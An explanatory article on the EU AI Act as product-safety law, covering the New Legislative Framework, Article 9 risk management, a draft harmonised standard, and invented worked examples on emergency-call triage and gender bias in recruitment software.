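# Product-safety regulation as a model for AI: risk management and cybersecurity duties for high-risk systems

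## How European product safety law works and how it came to cover AI

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels. The law bans some practices outright, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as software that scores exams or sorts CVs, carry the heaviest duties. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, carry transparency duties, and the Act sets no rules for the rest.

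The duties for high-risk systems fall mainly on the provider, who develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. The deployer is the organisation that then uses the system under its own authority. To regulate providers, the EU reused a method it had applied for decades to toys, lifts and medical devices. The current version of this method, the New Legislative Framework, dates from 2008. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the AI Act "a product safety legislation at heart".

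The EU amended the Act two years after it entered into force, before its high-risk duties had started to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those duties and altered the links between the Act and the older product laws.

### The New Approach and the New Legislative Framework

Until the mid-1980s the European Community, the EU's predecessor, wrote technical specifications into its product directives. National governments had to agree unanimously, so drafting was slow. There were eventually about 700 such directives.

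In 1979 a ruling by the European Court of Justice suggested another way. A German law had kept Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur, off the German market because it contained too little alcohol. The Court held that a country could exclude goods lawfully sold in another member state only where an essential public interest required it. This implied that European legislation needed to harmonise only the rules that protected such interests.

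On 7 May 1985 the Council (1985), where ministers from the national governments sit, turned this reasoning into policy with a resolution on a "new approach to technical harmonization and standards". Under the New Approach, legislation contains only essential requirements, which state in general terms the results a product must achieve. Standards organisations write the technical specifications. These are voluntary, but national authorities must presume that a product made to them meets the essential requirements. A manufacturer may use a different solution but must then prove that the product complies.

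A harmonised standard is a European standard written for this purpose at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows it gains the presumption of conformity for the requirements the standard covers. Three bodies write such standards: CEN, which works across many fields, CENELEC, which covers electrical engineering, and ETSI, which covers telecommunications. Kaminski and Selbst point out in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that these are private organisations, although EU law governs their work.

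The Council's resolution allows for the possibility that a standard is wrong. Under its safeguard clause, a member state that finds a product unsafe must take it off the market even if its documentation is in order. The state then tells the Commission whether the manufacturer missed the essential requirements, misapplied the standard, or followed a defective standard. If the standard was defective, the Commission can withdraw it from the official list, and products that follow it are then no longer presumed to meet the essential requirements.

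The New Approach suits only subjects where legislators can separate the result they want from the technical means of reaching it. The products under one law must also be similar enough to share a set of requirements, and their hazards must be suited to standardisation. Toys and lifts meet these conditions fairly well, but it is much less clear that software for ranking job applicants does.

Requirements and standards were not enough on their own, because authorities in one country had no particular reason to trust tests done in another. Between 1989 and 1993 the Council therefore added a common menu of procedures for showing conformity. In July 2008 the EU brought these pieces together in the New Legislative Framework. One part, Regulation (EC) No 765/2008, covers the CE mark and the accreditation of testing bodies. The other, Decision No 768/2008/EC, is a set of model clauses. The EU institutions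 have committed to copying its definitions, duties and procedures into each new product law, but the decision itself imposes nothing on companies directly. A 2019 regulation modernised the checks on goods already on sale and applies across some 70 product laws.

### A toy from design to recall

Suppose a company designs a cloth bear for babies, with plastic eyes. Under the essential requirement in the Toy Safety Directive of 2009, toys for children under three, and any parts that come off, must be too large for a child to swallow or inhale, but the directive gives no measurements.

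The harmonised standard EN 71-1 describes a pull test for parts such as eyes, and a cylinder, 31.7 millimetres across, that represents a young child's throat. If a toy bear's eye comes off in the test and fits entirely inside the cylinder, the bear fails. If the bear passes this and the other relevant tests, its manufacturer can rely on the presumption of conformity.

The next step is conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets its legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. The 2008 Decision sets out eight basic procedures, called modules A to H, and legislators choose among them for each product law. Under module A, internal control, the manufacturer does the whole assessment alone and keeps a technical file. The company can use module A for the bear if it has followed harmonised standards that cover all the bear's hazards. Otherwise it must take a specimen to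 a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. The notified body examines and certifies the design (module B), and the company then undertakes to make every bear to that design (module C). Under module H, one of the most demanding, a notified body audits the manufacturer's entire quality system. Legislators choose more demanding modules for more dangerous or more complex products, so lifts always require a notified body, which cloth bears often do not need.

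The company then signs an EU declaration of conformity. *EU Declaration of Conformity (EU DoC)*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA), defines this as a document in which the manufacturer indicates that the product meets all applicable requirements. The company also attaches the CE mark, which is its own statement of compliance and is not awarded by a public authority. With the mark, the bear can be sold anywhere in the EU.

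Most public control happens after products reach the market, through each country's market surveillance authorities. An inspector might buy the bear in a shop and find that its eyes come off after a few washes. The authority can order the company to correct the fault, withdraw the bear from shops or recall it from families, and it can warn other countries through the EU's rapid alert system. If the bear did meet EN 71-1, the standard itself may be inadequate. The authority judges the bear by the law in force when it first went on sale. This rule causes little trouble because a cloth bear stays the same product after that date.

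### Why the Commission chose this form for AI

The Commission planned no new regulation when it adopted its AI strategy in 2018. Smuha recounts that the Commission's own expert group then pointed to gaps in the law, civil society organisations asked for binding duties, and parts of industry wanted legal certainty. The Commission published a White Paper in February 2020 and a full proposal in April 2021.

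The internal market was one reason the EU regulated AI through product-safety law. Some member states had begun to consider AI rules of their own, and according to recital 3 of the Act, diverging national rules could fragment the market. The EU can legislate only where the treaties give it power, and, as Kaminski and Selbst explain, it justifies its product safety laws as regulation of the internal market. A law that treats AI systems as goods fits that power more easily than a general law on how employers or welfare offices should make decisions would have.

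Familiarity was another reason to regulate AI through product safety law. Many AI systems are part of products that already go through conformity assessment, and manufacturers could have faced two assessments of one device. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, show that the Commission already aimed to avoid this in its 2020 White Paper by adding the AI checks to existing procedures. This works only if the AI Act and the product laws use the same definitions and modules, which the New Legislative Framework provides.

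The Commission also wanted to keep technical detail out of the legislation. Its 2021 proposal let providers meet the requirements through standards, other specifications or general engineering knowledge, so that solutions could change with the state of the art. The argument is strong for a technology that changes as fast as AI, but it depends on somebody writing the standards in time.

This approach has a drawback for the people AI systems are used to assess. Kaminski and Selbst criticise the Act for treating AI systems as products when many of them work more like bureaucratic processes. They note that the Act gives individuals no right of redress, despite its stated concern for fundamental rights. A person can complain to a market surveillance authority, but that authority oversees the product, and whether an applicant should have got a job or loan falls under other laws.

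### Two routes into the high-risk class

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment. Section A of the annex lists eleven product laws, including those on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Section B includes the laws on cars, aircraft and, since 2026, machinery. Most of the Act does not apply directly to AI systems covered by Section B, and the EU is to write corresponding AI requirements into each sector's own rules.

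A safety component is one meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or one whose failure endangers them. The 2026 amending regulation narrowed the term because the European Union feared that the old wording made too many systems high-risk. Software used solely for convenience, efficiency or the non-safety side of quality control no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, an AI system that stops a lift's doors when it detects a person in the doorway is a safety component, but one that predicts which floor will be busy probably is not.

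This route uses the older laws to measure danger. If a product law lets manufacturers assess a type of product without an outside body in every case, AI inside that product stays out of the high-risk class, whatever the AI does. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, conclude that the resulting classification does not adequately account for risks specific to AI.

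Article 6(2) covers listed-use systems, which are high-risk because their use appears in Annex III. The annex has eight headings:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- access to essential services, such as credit and emergency response
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Most of these systems are not part of any physical product, and the harm they might cause is often discrimination or the loss of an opportunity. By covering them, the EU extended product safety law beyond its earlier scope. Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only improves work that a person has already completed. The provider decides this itself, but must document its assessment before the system goes on the market and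 enter the system in an EU database.

### The AI Act's version of each step

Articles 8 to 15 are the Act's essential requirements:

- **Article 8, compliance:** the system must meet all the requirements that follow, in light of its purpose and the state of the art.
- **Article 9, risk management:** the provider must run a continuous process to identify, document, mitigate and manage risk, as the law firm Taylor Wessing summarises it.
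- **Article 10, data:** the data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, representative and of high quality.
- **Article 11, technical documentation:** a file must show authorities and notified bodies how the system complies.
- **Article 12, record-keeping:** the system must log events automatically.
- **Article 13, transparency:** deployers must receive instructions that let them understand the system's output and use it properly.
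- **Article 14, human oversight:** people must be able to monitor the system, override its output and stop it.
- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** the system must perform consistently throughout its lifecycle and withstand errors and attacks, including attacks on AI-specific vulnerabilities, which arise from a model, its data or the way it processes inputs.

How far these duties reach depends on several definitions. Risk means the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and residual risk is what remains after protective measures. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies for the system, including its context and conditions. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that can be expected from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Since the provider writes the statement of purpose, it has considerable influence over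 which risks it must examine. A toymaker has similar influence when it chooses an age label, though people already know roughly how children use toys.

Article 16 lists the provider's duties. The provider must ensure that the system meets Articles 8 to 15, mark the system with its name and address, complete the conformity assessment, sign the declaration, attach the CE mark (on the packaging or documents if necessary) and register the system where the Act requires it. The provider must also keep the documentation for ten years and the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system does not comply, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system.

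Article 17 requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system, with written policies and procedures on thirteen matters, including design control, data management, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers. If harmonised standards do not cover every requirement, or the provider has not applied them in full, the provider must set out the other means it uses to comply. These duties are heavier than those of a toymaker under module A, who needs no formal quality system, although small AI providers may build theirs in a simplified form.

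Under Article 43, providers of most listed-use systems assess conformity through internal control, and only some biometric systems need a notified body. A system embedded in a product follows the assessment procedure in that product's own law, and the assessment must also cover Articles 8 to 15 and the quality management system. A new assessment is required after a substantial modification, which is a change after sale that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

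Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and analyses data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission was originally to impose a binding template for the plan, but the 2026 amending regulation replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

| Element of product law | The cloth bear | AI Act counterpart |
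|---|---|---|
| Essential requirements | No parts that a baby could swallow | Articles 8 to 15 |
| Harmonised standards and presumption of conformity | EN 71-1 | Article 40, with standards from CEN and CENELEC |
| Quality system | Only under some modules | Article 17, for every provider |
| Conformity assessment | Module A, or modules B and C | Article 43: internal control, a notified body or the product's own procedure |
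| Declaration and CE mark | Manufacturer signs and attaches | Articles 47 and 48: provider signs and attaches |
| Duties after sale | Follow up complaints, correct or recall | Articles 20, 72 and 73: correct or recall, monitor, report serious incidents |
| Public control | Market surveillance authority | Market surveillance authority or, for some systems, the Commission's AI Office |

The AI Act follows European product safety law closely but puts more weight on the time after sale. Article 9 describes risk management as a continuous process, and Article 15 calls for a level of performance that lasts for the system's whole lifecycle, because both the software and the data it processes can change during use.

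### Application dates and laws outside the EU

The duties apply from 2 December 2027 for listed-use systems and from 2 August 2028 for product-embedded systems. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively, because standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Act should be in full effect on 2 August 2028.

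The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit before that date may keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment, as long as the design stays the same. For systems intended for use by public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

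Smuha reports that countries in other regions have begun to look at the Act as a possible model. Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, as passed in December 2025, requires high-risk systems to undergo conformity assessment before use. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, was softer as enacted. It directed companies that offer "high-impact" AI to try to obtain certification in advance, but did not make certification a condition of sale.

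## Emergency-call triage: the risk management duty step by step

Software that ranks emergency calls by urgency is a good example of how the risk management duty in Article 9 of the AI Act works. Annex III lists this use as high-risk. The main danger is that the software ranks an emergency, such as a heart attack, as a minor complaint and the ambulance comes late.

The following example and all its figures are invented. A company sells triage software to a control centre that receives 100,000 emergency calls a year. Of these, 2,000 are critical, meaning that a delay could cause death or lasting injury. The software puts each call in a high-priority or a low-priority queue, and a critical call in the low-priority queue counts as a miss.

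The European Union amended several neighbouring provisions in 2026, including Articles 6 and 10, but did not change Article 9. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, has ten paragraphs.

### Finding and estimating the risks

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to establish, implement, document and maintain a risk management system. The provider must also review and update the system regularly under paragraph 2, so a single assessment before launch is not enough.

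The process starts with the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that arise when people use the system as intended. For the triage software these include missed heart attacks, poor speech recognition for callers with certain accents, and false alarms that tie up ambulances.

The provider then estimates and evaluates the risks under reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. For example, the instructions may tell dispatchers to listen again to every call in the low-priority queue. On a busy night, some will trust the ranking and skip this check. The provider can foresee this, so it must estimate how many more calls the centre would miss.

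The provider also evaluates risks found through post-market monitoring. Hospital records might show, for instance, that the software often misses strokes when the caller speaks slowly. Finally, the provider adopts "appropriate and targeted" measures to address the risks.

This last step is untidily drafted. It refers only to risks identified in the first step, which covers intended use, so a provider might conclude that it need not act on risks from misuse. But paragraph 5 calls for reducing the risks "identified and evaluated" under the whole of paragraph 2, which suggests that the provider must act on risks from misuse too. That reading is more sensible, since there would be little point in estimating the effect of skipped checks and then ignoring it.

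The Act does not specify how hard a provider must look for risks before those it has not found count as unforeseeable. One possible rule would require more effort the larger the possible harm, so a provider could hardly ever excuse a catastrophe as unforeseeable. Another, from the economics of accident law, would require the provider to keep searching as long as the next search costs less than the harm it can expect to prevent. Both rules would require the triage company to run its software on several years of recorded calls, which is cheap and likely to reveal faults. But the first could require an expensive search for a very rare fault that would misrank every call in the region at once, even if the second did not.

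Paragraph 3 limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design and development, or through adequate technical information. If a region has too few ambulances, callers will wait however well the software ranks them, and the triage company can do nothing about the shortage. An understaffed control room is a harder case, because the company cannot hire dispatchers but can state in its instructions how many low-priority calls one person can recheck in an hour.

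Under paragraph 9, the provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. A six-year-old who calls because a parent will not wake up may use words that rarely occur in recordings of adult callers.

### Reducing the risks in a set order

Paragraph 5 sets an order for the measures. The provider first eliminates or reduces risks through design, as far as technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, it adds mitigation and control measures where appropriate. It also gives deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training. In choosing measures, the provider must consider the knowledge and experience it can expect the deployer to have and the setting in which people will probably use the system.

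In the example, the first version of the software misses 3% of critical calls, or 60 a year. The company retrains it on more calls with unusual symptoms and makes it assign high priority more readily. The miss rate falls to 1%, or 20 calls. The company then adds a screen that prompts a dispatcher to listen again to each low-priority call. This catches half of the remaining misses and leaves 10. The instructions state the miss rate and the kinds of call the software handles worst, and training teaches dispatchers what to listen for.

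The order matters because the human check is the less dependable measure. If dispatchers are so busy that they catch only one miss in ten, the redesigned software leaves 18 missed calls, compared with 54 for the first version.

A measure against one risk can increase another, and paragraph 4 requires the provider to consider how its measures interact. Software that assigns high priority more readily will also assign it to more callers who do not need it. If false alarms rise from 5% to 8% of the 98,000 non-critical calls, the centre gets 2,940 more a year, and some will divert an ambulance from a patient who needs it. Paragraph 5 therefore requires both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system to be acceptable.

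Whether 10 missed calls is a good result also depends on how many the centre's dispatchers would miss without the software. Suppose they would miss 2% of critical calls.

| Arrangement | Critical calls missed | Number out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First version of the software | 3% | 60 |
| Dispatchers without AI | 2% | 40 |
| Redesigned software | 1% | 20 |
| Redesigned software with human check | 0.5% | 10 |

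On these figures, the first version would have made the service worse, but the final one makes it much better. If the dispatchers missed only 0.4% of critical calls, or 8 a year, even the final version would make the service worse. Article 9 does not mention comparing the system with the dispatchers' miss rate, although a control centre would surely want to do so before buying.

### Testing against thresholds set beforehand

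Under paragraphs 6 to 8, the provider tests the system to find the best risk management measures and to ensure that it performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements. Some of this testing must take place before the system goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance. Otherwise, the provider could look at the results first and choose a threshold that the system had passed.

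Suppose the triage company wants 95% confidence that its software misses fewer than 1% of critical calls. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of handling n independent critical calls without a miss would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when n reaches 299. A higher miss rate would make that chance smaller still. So if the software handles 300 critical test calls without a miss, the company can reject a miss rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Only one call in fifty is critical, so the company would have to collect about 15,000 incoming calls to find that many.

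This test is hard to pass. Software with a true miss rate of exactly 1%, like the redesigned version in the example, would fail it 95% of the time. Even with a miss rate of 0.5%, it would pass only about 22% of the time. The company could allow one miss and enlarge the test to 473 critical calls, which raises the chance of passing at 0.5% to about 32%. But the company must choose one plan before testing starts, because the calculation no longer holds if it extends the test only after seeing a miss.

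A low overall miss rate can also hide a high rate for one group. If one critical call in twenty concerns a child, about 15 of the 300 test calls do. If the software misses none of them, the provider can conclude only that the miss rate for children is below about 18%. A provider that takes paragraph 9 seriously would therefore need to collect extra calls about children. The test calls must also resemble the calls the software will receive. Recordings from one large city may be a poor guide to a rural region with different accents and longer journeys to hospital.

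The company needs to test the human check separately, because it cannot learn from old recordings how often tired dispatchers catch the system's misses. Paragraph 7 allows tests in real-world conditions under Article 60. That article, as the European Union amended it in 2026, lets a provider of a listed-use system run such tests at any time before the system goes on the market, alone or with prospective deployers.

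Many providers already have to follow risk management procedures under another EU law. Paragraph 10 lets them include the Article 9 steps in those procedures or combine the two. If the triage software also counted as a medical device, for example, the company could keep one process and one set of records. But it would have to widen that process, because Article 9 covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety.

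### A draft standard modelled on medical devices

Article 9 leaves most of the method open. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, May 2026) is the harmonised standard intended to supply it. Its introduction states that the standard rests on established principles of "product-safety-focused risk management". It is still a draft and gives no presumption of conformity yet. DIN, the German standards body, lists a public enquiry from 11 September to 11 November 2026 in its catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management* (2026).

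The draft is meant for organisations of any size that provide AI systems, and it covers the risks those systems pose to people. It does not cover risks to the organisation itself, so the triage company cannot count the cost of a lawsuit as a harm. Damage to property, the environment or infrastructure counts when it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. An annex deals with fundamental rights separately.

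Risk analysis in the draft follows a chain from hazard through risk scenario and hazardous situation to harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one that exposes people to it. For a missed heart attack the chain could run as follows:

- **Hazard:** the software is poor at recognising heart attacks that callers describe as indigestion.
- **Risk scenario:** a woman calls with nausea and an aching jaw, the software gives her low priority, and no dispatcher listens to the call again.
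- **Hazardous situation:** she waits at home with an untreated heart attack while ambulances go to other people.
- **Harm:** she dies or suffers lasting heart damage.

Splitting the event this way helps the provider find measures. Retraining the software addresses the hazard, a second listener interrupts the scenario, and a call back after ten minutes shortens the hazardous situation. The split also helps the provider estimate the probability of harm. Makers of medical devices often multiply the probability that a hazardous situation occurs by the probability that it then causes harm. If the centre misses 10 critical calls in 100,000 and one such delay in five is fatal, the software contributes to about two deaths per 100,000 calls.

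The draft requires the provider's managers to put the process into practice, review it and have a policy for setting risk acceptability criteria, which determine whether a residual risk may remain. Other clauses cover staff competence, a risk management plan and the risk management file, which contains the test plan and the records the process produces.

The draft's hierarchy of risk control corresponds to the order of measures in Article 9(5). After applying the hierarchy, the provider verifies the measures, evaluates each residual risk, checks that it has dealt with every risk, evaluates the overall residual risk and then reviews the whole process. After sale, the provider collects information, reviews it and decides what action to take. If the control centre's records showed 25 missed calls in a year instead of the expected 10, the provider would have to revisit its estimates and might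 have to change the software.

Much of this comes from ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices. The draft takes its definition of the risk management file directly from the standard's European edition. Most of the draft's clauses follow the same order as the standard's, from management responsibilities through risk analysis, evaluation and control to overall residual risk, review and activities after sale. The main additions are a clause on testing, a longer treatment of acceptability criteria and the material on fundamental rights.

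ISO 14971, the medical device standard, has a separate clause on benefit-risk analysis. If a residual risk fails the manufacturer's criteria and the manufacturer cannot practicably reduce it further, the manufacturer may show that the device's medical benefits outweigh the risk. The AI draft's clause headings include no equivalent, though a provider could still build benefits into its criteria.

Medical-device committees have been more cautious about changing their own method to account for AI. CEN-CENELEC's *prCEN ISO/TS 24971-2*, a guidance project on machine learning in medical devices, leaves the ISO 14971 process unchanged and adds advice on applying it. The advice includes testing trained models on separate data and setting acceptance criteria early in development, according to iTeh's catalogue entry for a later draft, *FprCEN ISO/TS 24971-2*.

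Like ISO 14971, the AI draft requires objective criteria for risk acceptability but fixes no acceptable level of risk. The triage company might accept up to 15 missed critical calls per 100,000 calls and a competitor might accept 30, and both criteria would be objective. The company's software, with 10 misses, would meet both criteria, while a product with 25 misses would meet only the competitor's. Toymakers have no such choice under the toy standard EN 71-1, which sets the same test cylinder width for all of them.

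### Why the product model suits emergency triage

Emergency triage may be the listed use that most resembles a traditional product. The main harm is physical injury or death, which product safety law has always dealt with. This harm can also be counted, because control centres record their calls and hospitals can later report which patients were critically ill. The provider can therefore express the danger as a rate, compare two versions of the software, and check after sale whether the rate has changed.

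Engineers can often trace a miss to the design as well, much as a toymaker can find out why a bear's eye came off. They can replay the recording to see whether the software got the caller's words wrong, misclassified the symptoms or set the threshold for high priority too high, then correct the fault and run the same call again. A legal duty on the provider therefore falls on the party best able to fix the problem. The setting also helps, because the software has one purpose and the provider can reach its trained users with instructions.

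Product-safety risk management does not fit emergency-call triage perfectly. A control centre may never learn that it missed a call if nobody links its records to the hospital's, and some patients would have died however quickly the ambulance came. The human check also depends on staffing, which the deployer controls. Makers of hospital equipment face similar problems but still manage risk under ISO 14971. A more serious problem is that the software could miss a larger share of calls from people with a foreign accent. An acceptable average miss rate would then hide discrimination, a harm that counting injuries does not fully capture.

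### How much risk reduction is enough

The company in the example has reduced its misses from 60 to 10. Under Article 9(5), it may sell the software only if the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not define "acceptable". For most listed-use systems, the provider makes this judgment without an outside assessor, so how much the company must spend on reducing risk depends on what "acceptable" means.

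The Commission's 2021 proposal had a stricter test, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. The phrase came from medical-device law. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argues that this test was unworkable. The medical-device regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risk only as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, but the AI proposal left out that limit.

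Their main evidence comes from medical devices. ISO 14971 had treated "as far as possible" much like "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a test that gives some weight to cost. The Commission objected in 2010, and manufacturers then had to reduce risks without taking economic considerations into account. An association of notified bodies reported uncertainty about when manufacturers should stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised clients to move their cost calculations into a separate document. These industry reactions suggest that companies kept weighing costs but stopped showing that they did, though they don't show that devices became less safe.

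Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a test of reasonableness like the one courts use in negligence cases. It weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and how far it reduces the usefulness of the activity. For example, a speed limit of five kilometres per hour would prevent many deaths, but hardly anyone wants one. They accept that companies have an interest in overstating costs, so they would resolve uncertainty in favour of precaution and give regulators and affected people a say in what counts as acceptable. They also suggest the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) standard as a compromise, because it generally requires companies to reduce a risk unless the burden of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

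The EU institutions adopted some of the changes these authors supported. The final Article 9 covers "reasonably foreseeable" risks, requires "appropriate and targeted" measures, and obliges providers to reduce risk through design "as far as technically feasible". The Council added paragraph 3, which limits the article to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce. But the final text omits several of the Parliament's proposals. Providers do not have to involve outside experts and stakeholders or weigh measures against a system's benefits, and the risk must be "judged" acceptable, where the Parliament had written "reasonably judged".

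Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the final text as a version of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which the provider must keep reducing risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits. On this reading, nobody should deploy the system if the risk is still unacceptable after state-of-the-art measures. The standard also becomes stricter over time, because a fault that no one can fix today may be routine to fix in a few years. Teichmann's reading is workable, but neither ALARP nor gross disproportion appears in Article 9, and the Commission rejected ALARP for medical devices.

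An economic reading would be more lenient, requiring a measure only if the harm it prevents outweighs its cost. Its supporters can argue that stricter rules waste money and could keep useful systems off the market. They can also point out that the Act aims to support innovation as well as protect people.

Suppose the triage company could add a second, independently trained model that rechecks every low-priority call. It would cost €3 million a year and prevent 5 of the 10 remaining misses. If society values preventing a miss at €400,000 on average, the benefit is €2 million. Under the economic test, the company could leave the model out. An ALARP test would require it if costs counted as grossly disproportionate only above three times the benefit, which here is €6 million. A literal reading of "as far as technically feasible" would require the model regardless of cost.

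The text does not clearly favour one of these results. The literal reading gives the design clause its plain meaning but leaves "reasonably" in paragraph 3 and "appropriate" in paragraph 2 with little effect. The economic reading is hard to reconcile with "technically feasible", which refers to what engineers can do, not what it costs. ALARP falls between the two and is the safer choice for a provider that wants to take costs into account, because it requires every measure the economic test requires and some others.

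Commentators also disagree about whether a system's benefits can make a residual risk acceptable. If they can, the triage company may argue that 10 missed calls are acceptable because dispatchers alone would miss 40. The same reasoning would count against a system that missed 10 calls where dispatchers missed 8, even if its designers had done everything possible. Article 9 never mentions benefits, and the EU institutions left out the Parliament's clause that did, which is a reason not to count them. But it is hard to see how anyone could judge whether 10 missed emergency calls are acceptable without asking how many would be missed otherwise.

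A harmonised standard that sets no level of risk cannot settle these disagreements. A provider that follows it may gain the presumption that its process is sound, but an authority or court could still find that it accepted too much risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that standards bodies should set such levels, because their members come mostly from industry and have little experience of human rights.

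An authority or court will often review a provider's decision because someone has died, and people who know the outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The best defence is a risk management file that shows what the provider knew at the time, which criteria it had set and which measures it rejected as too expensive. That defence would be much harder to make for a company that had hidden its cost calculations in a separate document, as the medical-device consultants advised.

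## Recruitment software: when the harm is a violation of rights

Annex III also lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Its provider must follow the same Article 9 process as the triage company, but the main danger is discrimination rather than injury. Applicants could lose the chance of a job because of their sex, ethnic origin or another protected characteristic.

In this invented example, a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer interviews the top 300. The applicants are 1,000 women and 1,000 men, all equally qualified. The first version of the tool shortlists 120 women and 180 men. The company discovers that the tool marks applicants down for career gaps, which are more common among the women. The company gives this factor less weight, and the retuned version shortlists 140 women and 160 men.

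| | First version | Retuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Women shortlisted | 120 (12%) | 140 (14%) |
| Men shortlisted | 180 (18%) | 160 (16%) |
| Women's rate as a share of men's | 67% | 87.5% |
| Women missing compared with an equal split | 30 | 10 |

### Probability, severity and the acceptable remainder

The provider first needs to estimate the probability of the harm. An equal split would put 150 women on the shortlist, so a woman's probability of losing a place to the bias is 3% with the first version and 1% with the second. But if the harm is defined as at least one woman losing a place in a recruitment round, its probability is close to 100% with both versions.

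*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that the Act does not specify which event to count when estimating the probability of harm. The paper compares the problem to a 40% chance of rain, which could mean that it rains on 40% of such days or for 40% of the day. A single use of an AI system is usually unlikely to cause harm, but the probability that at least one use causes harm within a year can be high.

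Small samples add to the uncertainty. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 140 and 160 about one time in five, so the employer cannot tell from this round whether the retuned tool is still biased. A gap as large as the first version's would arise by chance only about once in 6,000 rounds. Gasiola and colleagues warn that a provider who treats unobserved harm as having zero probability has a reason to collect little data. They call such tactics "risk hacking" and recommend estimating probability in several ways. The provider of a ranking tool cannot use risk hacking to leave the high-risk class, because Article 6(3) keeps every listed system that profiles people in that class, but it could still do so in its risk management file.

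Severity is harder to measure. If the employer hires 30 of the 300 people it interviews, a woman who loses an interview place loses, on average, a one-in-ten chance of a job. Women would therefore lose an average of three jobs under the first version and one under the second. A provider could convert these losses into wages, but the total would leave out the wrong of being ranked lower for being a woman.

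Money can sometimes measure the harm from a rights violation. Gasiola and colleagues mention a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to someone whose personal data it had unlawfully sent abroad. But they consider money an unnatural unit for rights such as freedom of expression, and suggest ranking interferences on a scale from low to very high. Courts already make such comparisons when they decide that one right outweighs another.

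The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them for each harm and add the results. A very severe but unlikely harm then gets a low score. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act instead follows a "severity-first" approach, in which probability matters only after severity. They cite the ban on police use of real-time facial recognition in public places, which applies, with some exceptions, however rarely the harm occurs. They also think the Act weighs a system's benefits and the cost of regulating it, and conclude that quantifying risk is compatible with protecting rights. This approach works fairly well for deciding which kinds of system to regulate, but it is less helpful to a company deciding whether it is acceptable for recruitment software to leave out ten women.

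The company could set a criterion, such as requiring the women's rate to be at least 80% of the men's. American agencies adopted this rule of thumb for employment selection in 1978. The first version would fail and the retuned version would pass. But a provider that adopts the criterion accepts in advance that some women will lose a place because of their sex.

### What a court asks under equality law

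Directive 2006/54/EC, the EU's law on equal treatment of women and men at work, has no such cut-off. Its rule on indirect discrimination covers apparently neutral criteria that put one sex at a particular disadvantage. An employer may use such a criterion only if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Once an applicant has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none.

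A large gap can therefore be lawful. A haulage company that needs drivers, for example, may require a lorry licence even if far fewer women than men hold one. But even a small gap can be unlawful if the employer has no good justification for it. This is true of the ten missing women if the tool still marks down career breaks and these do not predict how well people do the job.

This test is not always stricter than a numerical limit. The applicant must first show a disadvantage, and a court might decide that 140 women against 160 men is too small a difference, or too likely to be due to chance, to shift the burden of proof. She would have a much better case with 120 women against 180 men.

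Outperforming humans is also a weaker defence here. If triage software misses fewer heart attacks than dispatchers do, that is a strong argument for using it. But suppose human recruiters at the same employer used to shortlist 100 women and 200 men. Both versions of the tool would be an improvement, but the employer could not justify the remaining disadvantage by pointing out that it used to be worse.

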